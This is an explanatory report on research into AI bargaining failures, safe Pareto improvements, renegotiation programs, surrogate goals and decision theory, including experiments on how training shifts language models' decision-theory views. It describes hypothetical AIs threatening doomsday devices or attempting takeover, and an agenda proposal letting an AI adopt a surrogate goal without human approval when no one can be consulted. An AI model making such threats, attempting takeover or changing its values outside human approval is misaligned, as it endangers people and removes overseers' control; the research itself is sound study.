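In 2026 DiGiovanni explained in detail why conditional commitments may fail to prevent a clash, even between AIs that can make any conditional commitment credible and have no private information. These commitments seem to offer a more direct solution because Bob can try to avoid a clash by making his demand depend on Alice's.

Suppose Alice registers her program on a trusted server, and Bob can inspect it before he chooses his own. If he looks, he can pick a compatible demand. But Alice, who chooses her program without knowing whether he will look, can include a clause that demands more if he does. She may reason that Bob would probably look only if he meant to adapt to what he found, so looking is evidence that he will concede. If she can't write such a clause, she can watch the server and commit to a high demand as soon as he visits it. Bob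 must therefore either look, which avoids a fight but probably gets him a worse deal, or commit without looking.

Bob could instead commit blind to a program that adapts on his behalf. It would start with a high demand and lower it if the two programs' demands were incompatible. Alice can respond to this too by demanding more from any program that backs down after a clash. In the Chicken example, a program that dares but settles for 20 when the other program also dares will always get 20 against an opponent that never backs down. If Bob expects this and can tolerate the risk of a fight, he may choose a program that never adapts.

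The argument does not show that Bob will take the risk. DiGiovanni denies that failure is inevitable or that rational agents must risk a costly conflict. Alice's clause is also risky, since Bob may refuse to give way after seeing her program. An updateless Bob might refuse, but refusing would help him only if Alice had expected it when she wrote the clause.

### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni's proposed exception is the renegotiation program, a way of making a safe Pareto improvement. It contains an ordinary bargaining program and makes that program's demands of everyone. If the other side also has a renegotiation program and the two ordinary programs would end in conflict, each side proposes a less harmful outcome, and they carry it out if their proposals match.

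In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands a 50 per cent share for its values. B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. If they use only these programs, B triggers the device. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but after failing to agree, both propose to attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. They still fight for control, but the result is less destructive for both.

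Alice cannot exploit Bob's renegotiation program as she could a program that backs down, because it departs from his ordinary program only if she makes the same demands she would have made against the ordinary one. If she demands more because he is willing to renegotiate, she faces the original conflict. Renegotiating also does not require Bob to accept a smaller share, since the renegotiated outcome may be a less destructive way of fighting over the same prize.

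The two sides have to propose the same alternative, which could start a new bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by letting each program announce a *set* of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap. The players have to share this rule, but they argue that the players have no reason to bargain over it, because each can adjust its set to cancel any advantage a rule gives.

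### The guaranteed minimum

The paper's main theorem concerns a payoff level called the Pareto meet minimum. For each player *i*, this is the payoff from the Pareto-optimal outcome that the player likes least. Formally, it is the lowest value of *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) over all *a* in *E*, where *E* is the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes and *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) is player *i*'s payoff from outcome *a*.

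In a game called Costly War, for example, two countries can divide a territory worth 100 however they like, but if they fail to agree, they fight a war that leaves each with an expected payoff of −50. Each country's least preferred efficient outcome is the one in which the other takes everything, so the minimum is 0 for both. The table compares this game with two from earlier in the report.

| Game | Payoffs if bargaining fails | Pareto meet minimum |
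|---|---|---|
| Costly War | −50, −50 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken over 100 units | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

To reach the minimum in Costly War, each country adds outcomes to the set it will accept if war would otherwise follow. The first adds every outcome that gives the second exactly 0 and itself 0 or more. The second does the reverse. The additions overlap only where both get 0, which is as good for each as conceding the whole territory without a fight. Neither country offers the other more than it would get by conceding everything, so the offers should give neither a reason to bargain harder.

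DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a player never expects to do worse by extending its program in this way, whatever program it was going to use. If both players do so, each gets at least the minimum, even if they predict each other wrongly or disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky's ladder of concessions can give the same guarantee once both sides use it, but this theorem also shows that each side has a reason to extend its program.

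The theorem requires players to know one another's payoffs, read one another's code and choose their programs independently. When two programs have the same expected payoff, players must prefer the one that accepts more outcomes. Each player must also be certain that a counterpart that never renegotiates will treat a renegotiation program just as it would treat the ordinary program inside it, and that a counterpart that does renegotiate will not punish the added outcomes by withdrawing others. The paper calls these assumptions mild, but the researchers have since described them as arguably strong.

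The bound is also tight, so the same assumptions cannot guarantee appreciably more. If each country thinks the other will probably accept nearly everything it asks for, each offers almost nothing above the minimum, and they end up close to 0 with the territory's value still unclaimed. The paper proves that this can happen even if players renegotiate many times and improve the outcome each time. The guarantee therefore protects against the worst results of a failed bargain but leaves most of the original dispute unresolved.

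### Finnveden's objection

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who commented on the paper, found a problem with the claim that nobody would punish the extended program. The program offers its fallback to any counterpart that uses this type of renegotiation, however aggressively it behaves, so a counterpart risks less by being aggressive.

Suppose one country in Costly War could renegotiate to a guaranteed 40, or hold out for 90 and risk failure. If failure means war at −50, holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 64 per cent. If failure means the fallback at 0, a chance above about 44 per cent is enough. The country that offered the fallback may then lose a better deal because of that offer. The theorem assumes this will not happen.

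The proposed fix is to offer the fallback only to a counterpart that doesn't bargain harder because of it. A country that held out for 90 in response to the offer would then face war again, and the original threshold would return. DiGiovanni thinks this fix looks straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed that it works formally. The published paper keeps the unconditional offer.

Finnveden and James Faville raised a further problem that the repair may not solve. Agents might avoid using detailed information about each other, for fear of exploitation, and rely only on crude information, such as whether the counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all. An agent that refuses to use them could then demand more from every agent that does. An agent that uses them can withhold the fallback from one that refuses, but may still face the higher demand.

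### What the 2026 agenda leaves open

The agenda treats these beliefs about counterparts as an open problem, along with the assumption that agents commit independently. Real agents may announce a commitment early to influence others. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument still holds if they do, but wants to check it more carefully.

Agents must also be able to verify what a counterpart *would* have done in other circumstances. An agent could instead use a surrogate goal, which is a new goal it gives its successor so that threats target that goal rather than what the agent originally cared about. If the successor concedes as readily as before, a threatener loses almost nothing by switching targets, and carrying out the threat does less harm to the original goal. A changed goal might be easier to verify than a hypothetical demand. But surrogate goals may work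 only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments.

Another open question is what an agent must promise about its demands. An agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part satisfies a condition called participation independence. It still violates a stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out. In that case, the prospect of a less harmful conflict has already raised its demand. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have not settled whether counterparts would insist on the stricter condition. If they would, developers would need to plan the order of an AI's decisions more carefully.

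DiGiovanni expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone.

It also plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments, or overlook or misunderstand safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) outlines a workflow for these tests and a rough standard for what counts as an unambiguous failure. The agenda's evidence so far is anecdotal. It suggests that models reason poorly about the subject even when given substantial background material, though they help with some conceptual tasks. This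 is weak evidence about much more capable systems, but it counts against assuming that general ability already brings skill at this kind of bargaining.

The optimists expect a well-designed agent to respond to everything it learns in ways that make hard demands unprofitable. DiGiovanni and Soto reply that a counterpart may still make a hard demand if it believes that responsive agents tend to give in. The two sides disagree about whether agents can gain from making their choices conditional on each other's without inviting higher demands. DiGiovanni's best candidate for achieving this is renegotiation programs, but they still rely on what each agent believes the other will do with the offer.

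## The view that acausal decision theories win out

DiGiovanni's case against the Fair Policy assumes that agents choose their demands more or less independently. Acausal decision theories could undermine that assumption. If capable agents all reasoned in the same acausal way, each could treat its own choice as settling what the others choose, and an agent that demanded too much would have to expect the same from everyone else. Some people think capable agents will all come to reason this way because acausal theories serve them better than causal decision theory (CDT).

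In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni disputes the main arguments that acausal decision theories win out. He says he is very sympathetic to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, which CDT advises against, and that he accepted only with great reluctance that competition may not favour agents who take one box.

### Cooperation between transparent programs

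In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is brittle, since a trivial difference in the code prevents cooperation. Researchers have designed more robust programs. One of them, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it exists, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this conditional from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate, and each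 FairBot finds that proof. Andrew Critch showed in 2016 that a version of the argument works for programs with limited time to search for proofs.

Oesterheld's "robust program equilibrium" uses simulation instead. If each program ran the other to see what it would do, neither would finish. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the result. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations stops after 1/*ε* steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that move, so both copies cooperate.

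The program also gives other opponents a reason to cooperate. Suppose cooperating costs a player one point and gives the other player two. If the opponent cooperates with probability *q*, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q*. The opponent's expected score is then 2*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*q*. If *ε* is below one half, this score rises with *q*, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. Critch later argued in *Acausal normalcy* that proofs need much less computation than simulations, because arguments about each other can be nested without an endless regress.

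Some writers think that only acausal reasoners can benefit from such programs. The introduction to logical decision theory on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, describes a pure CDT agent that refuses to cooperate with a FairBot because it can't change what the FairBot has already played. Critch wrote in 2016 that CDT is an inadequate framework for algorithms that reason about each other's source code. The argument is strongest when the agent is the program being inspected. If its code makes it defect whenever the other player's move is already fixed, a FairBot will find no proof that the agent cooperates, so it will defect too.

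DiGiovanni agrees that a CDT agent will defect if it can only choose between "cooperate" and "defect". But if the agent instead chooses a program that its opponent then reads, its choice can causally affect the opponent's move. Against a FairBot, submitting another FairBot leads to mutual cooperation, and submitting a program that always defects leads to mutual defection, so CDT recommends submitting the FairBot. The same reasoning applies to Oesterheld's program.

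He also reads Critch charitably, as claiming only that a CDT agent won't reason about how its decisions logically determine its own algorithm. Such an agent could still adopt a program that does reason this way. So AIs need an acausal theory for this kind of cooperation only if they have no chance to adopt a suitable program before others inspect them.

### Job interviews and poker faces

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that Newcomblike problems are everywhere because people constantly leak information about how they make decisions, and others act on it. One of his examples is a job interview. A candidate who knows they will be bold comes across as confident, which makes the interviewer view them favorably. Soares concludes that the candidate should resolve to be bold. He adds that a CDT agent that kept this resolution would not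 be using causal reasoning during the interview.

DiGiovanni agrees with the advice but thinks the resolution works causally, by changing the candidate's manner and therefore the interviewer's opinion. If the resolution is binding, the candidate has no other option during the interview, so keeping it can't violate CDT. A candidate who made no resolution and notices they are being shy can't reverse the first impression with one bold answer. Acting boldly may still build their confidence for the next question, but that effect is causal too.

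An evidential decision theorist might object that a bold answer is still good news, because confident people tend to make good impressions. Suppose half of all candidates are confident by temperament and half are shy. Confident candidates give bold answers 90 per cent of the time and make a good first impression 90 per cent of the time. For shy candidates, both figures are 10 per cent. The answer has no effect on the first impression. Then 82 per cent of candidates who answer boldly have made a good impression, compared with 18 per cent of those who answer timidly. But a candidate who already knows they are shy has a 10 per cent chance of having made a good impression whichever answer they give.

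This is the Tickle Defense, which says that an agent who already knows its own inclinations learns nothing more about them from its act. The name comes from a puzzle in which a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. If the lesion causes smoking by producing an urge, or "tickle", a person who has noticed the urge learns nothing more about their health by lighting a cigarette. Causal and evidential decision theories then favor the same choice. DiGiovanni claims only that people often know themselves well enough for any remaining correlation to be too weak to change the best choice, and he doesn't count such cases as Newcomblike.

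He gives similar answers to two of Soares's other examples. In one, a person's trustworthiness affects both their decisions and the tiny facial expressions that others judge them by. DiGiovanni suggests that seriously considering a betrayal produces the suspicious expression, so the link is causal. In the other, poker players reveal their strategy through their faces. He replies that keeping a poker face is just a way of controlling the signals one sends.

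In a comment on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Chris Leong objected that a poker player who tries to look like someone who won't fold is not the same as one who is certain not to fold. DiGiovanni answered that being a certain kind of person is a habit that people cultivate over time, and that it causally affects how others treat them. Leong replied that trying to cultivate a habit still differs from having it. Leong is right that people can't fake every signal, but this shows only that a player benefits from having a certain character, not that a player who lacks it can gain anything acausally by acting as if they had it.

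AIs may face more Newcomblike problems than people do, because others can study their policies directly. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. If other drivers know that cars of its type are always careful, they cut in front of it more often, and driving assertively on one day won't change what they expect. A manufacturer choosing a policy for the whole fleet can take the drivers' reaction into account as an effect of its choice, but a car that judges each manoeuvre separately can't. Bell and colleagues believe such dynamics are common when AI systems interact with other agents, though they think most real situations are only partly Newcomblike.

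Philosophers still disagree about whether even Newcomb's original problem could arise. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) presents scenarios meant to show that it could. DiGiovanni's claim is about how often such problems occur, so it doesn't require them to be impossible.

### Soares's trade

The best-known argument for acausal theories is that they make agents richer. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with far more money than people who take both, so defenders of one-boxing ask why CDT's supporters aren't rich if they are so rational.

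Soares gives an example that involves no predictor. Alice and Bob both know that the market will offer them one of two trades, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. They can't make side payments. If each accepts only the trade that benefits them, one of them always refuses and neither gains anything. If both accept whichever trade comes up, each gains $499,999.50 on average. Soares says that logical decision theorists will accept either trade without any prior arrangement.

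DiGiovanni replies that a CDT agent could commit in advance to accepting either trade, since committing has a high expected value at that point. Soares's supporters may answer that logical decision theorists don't need to anticipate the trade. But suppose Bob adopts logical decision theory only after learning that he is the one who will lose a dollar. His acceptance helps him only if it settles what Alice would have done in the opposite case. DiGiovanni thinks the claim that it does needs a separate argument, because two agents can consult the same theory and still reason differently.

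The commenter interstice objected to this answer, arguing that if CDT agents do well only by committing to act like logical decision theorists, competition seems to favour logical decision theory after all. And if they make such commitments all the time, interstice added, they shouldn't have the bargaining problems that DiGiovanni describes elsewhere in the essay. Leong similarly argued that if CDT agents often rewrite themselves to follow another theory, that theory is outcompeting CDT.

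One of DiGiovanni's two replies was that following logical decision theory would not be enough for agents to avoid bargaining problems, since their reasoning could still differ. If an agent is confident enough that its counterpart will give in to a high demand, it may even have an incentive to make its reasoning less like the counterpart's.

His other reply was that selection favours agents whose observed commitments lead others to treat them better, but doesn't favour the same conduct when nobody observes it in time to respond. LessWrong users call the decision procedure that a CDT agent would choose for its future self "son-of-CDT". In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has switched to this procedure takes one box if the predictor examined it after the switch. If the predictor examined it before the switch, the agent takes both boxes, because the switch came too late to affect the prediction.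 A logical decision theorist takes one box in either case.

### A one-off Counterfactual Mugging

DiGiovanni and interstice applied their positions to the counterfactual mugging, a coin-toss puzzle in which an updateless agent pays $100 if the coin lands tails. DiGiovanni suggested that selection would work against an agent that pays if the encounter is truly a one-off. Interstice replied that a CDT agent would commit before the toss to paying, or commit to paying in all similar situations. DiGiovanni explained that he meant a case in which the agent faces the request without having had a chance to commit.

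Agents disposed to pay can do better even if they never had a chance to commit, because the predictor responds to their disposition. Imagine 1,000 agents that have always been disposed to pay and 1,000 that have not. The predictor examines them all and then tosses a coin for each. About half of the payers get heads and receive $10,000, and the rest get tails and lose $100, so the payers average about $4,950 each. The non-payers get nothing. Selection would disfavor paying only if it acted just on the agents who saw tails, or if nobody had examined the agents before asking them to pay.

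Interstice is therefore right about the standard version of the puzzle, but this doesn't do much to support the Fair Policy. DiGiovanni's more relevant example is a commitment race, where counterparts won't see an agent's commitment before making their own. A disposition to make fair demands may then bring no reward, and DiGiovanni doubts that selection strongly favours that disposition when an agent's values and beliefs make a higher demand look better.

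### What training selects for

DiGiovanni also cites evidence that some learning methods push agents towards causal behaviour. Bell and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action from experience and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy (the probability that the agent will take one box) but not what the agent will do on a particular occasion. The table gives the expected rewards.

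| Probability of taking one box | Reward for one box | Reward for both boxes | Policy's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is always to take one box. But whatever policy the agent currently follows, it finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more, so it learns to do that more often and ends up with 5 per round instead of 10. Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if such an agent settles on a policy, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action the agent takes is the best available, given that it follows that policy. In this game, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. In some other games, the agent never settles on any policy.

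The theorem assumes that the agent eventually almost always picks the action it rates highest, and that its estimates become accurate. Accuracy normally requires it to keep trying every action. An agent that stops exploring can settle on taking one box because it never discovers what taking both would pay. The result also depends on the predictor. If the predictor forecasts each act with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the agent faces an ordinary learning problem and can learn that taking one box pays better. Learners that assign values to whole policies instead of actions also tend to find the policy with the highest evidential expected value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes up this approach, implementing an agent that evaluates policies more directly in simple Newcomblike games.

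Scott Garrabrant made a related argument about an evidential agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Suppose the agent starts by cooperating but occasionally defects at random to learn. The opponent can't predict these defections, so the agent does better when it defects and concludes that defecting is better. The opponent then learns to expect defection and defects too.

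These results count against the idea that training will automatically produce acausal agents because such agents earn more. But the results don't show that CDT agents would win a competition for resources. In Newcomb's problem, the learner that Bell and colleagues describe ends up with half the reward of an agent that always takes one box. If the two competed for resources and the predictor treated both alike, the one-boxer would do better.

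A 2026 experiment showed that this kind of training can also change the opinions a language model expresses. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above average. If eight responses cooperate and eight defect, the cooperators average about −0.07 points and the defectors about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though responses score 0 when they all defect and 1 when they all cooperate.

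After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On 130 questions about attitudes from a benchmark by Oesterheld and colleagues, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The researchers stress that they chose an unusually simple setting to make the effect detectable with few resources, and that developers might easily override it with other training. A commenter pointed out that competition between whole groups of models could have the opposite effect, since groups that cooperate score higher.

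Untrained models mostly favour acausal theories. The same researchers found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's logical decision theory, in all 100 samples. An informal survey in early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, found that all seven models tested took one box in Newcomb's problem. Six also chose to smoke in the smoking puzzle, as functional decision theory recommends, and the seventh declined to answer.

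Such answers may not reflect how models reach decisions. When the survey's author reduced the million dollars to $1,001, two models switched to taking both boxes. Even evidential reasoning then favours taking both, because with a 99 per cent accurate predictor the expected payoff is about $1,010 for both boxes and $991 for one. Grok did this calculation and still took one box. The models may also be repeating views common in online writing about decision theory. In the discussion of the Kimi experiment, one of the benchmark's developers read the models' acausal leanings as evidence that AI companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant multi-agent training.

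The people or models that judge an AI's actions during training could also influence its decisions. Oesterheld (2019) showed that when an overseer rewards an agent according to the expected value of its actions, the agent's behaviour can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as the agent's own. An AI trained this way might take one box because its overseer approves of it.

### Measuring success

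The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reached a similarly mixed conclusion in *On Functional Decision Theory*, after reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on the theory for a journal. He considers someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and knows they will never face a similar threat again. A CDT agent pays, while a functional decision theorist refuses and is ruined. But blackmailers who can predict the refusal will threaten functional decision theorists less often. Which agent does better depends on whether one counts only people already facing blackmail or also those who avoided it. It also depends on the environment, since someone might set out to punish functional decision theorists.

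Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime by following functional decision theory. But evolution or a designer could get similar benefits by changing what a CDT agent cares about. If cooperating takes one point from an agent and gives its copy two, an agent that cares equally about both players will cooperate without any acausal reasoning. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying will deter blackmailers.

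In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) extend the point to the general idea that people should choose the decision theory that "wins". Winning might mean never choosing something that is certain to be worse than an alternative, but many theories pass that test. It might mean doing well in the long run, but results about the long run assume that agents can keep trying after a failure, which an irreversible commitment may prevent. A good track record helps only if there is reason to think the same causes will operate in future. And if winning means behaving in ways that seem intuitively right, it can't independently justify those intuitions.

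A commenter on *Winning isn't enough* defended the use of "winning" in Newcomb's problem. The commenter argued that how an agent decides affects which situations it gets into, so an analysis that takes the contents of the boxes as given may include situations the agent's own choice would have ruled out. Supporters of CDT reply that once the boxes are full or empty, taking both always brings $1,000 more. Both claims are true, but the commenter is comparing agents with different dispositions, while supporters of CDT are comparing the acts open to one agent whose boxes are already filled. Choosing between these comparisons already means taking a side on decision theory.

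Counting the resources agents end up with would be more neutral, and it is the measure that matters for predicting which AIs will be common. DiGiovanni's opponents expect acausal agents to end up with more resources across a wide range of environments. He thinks they do so only where others can detect and reward their dispositions, and that CDT agents can often get the same rewards by making commitments.
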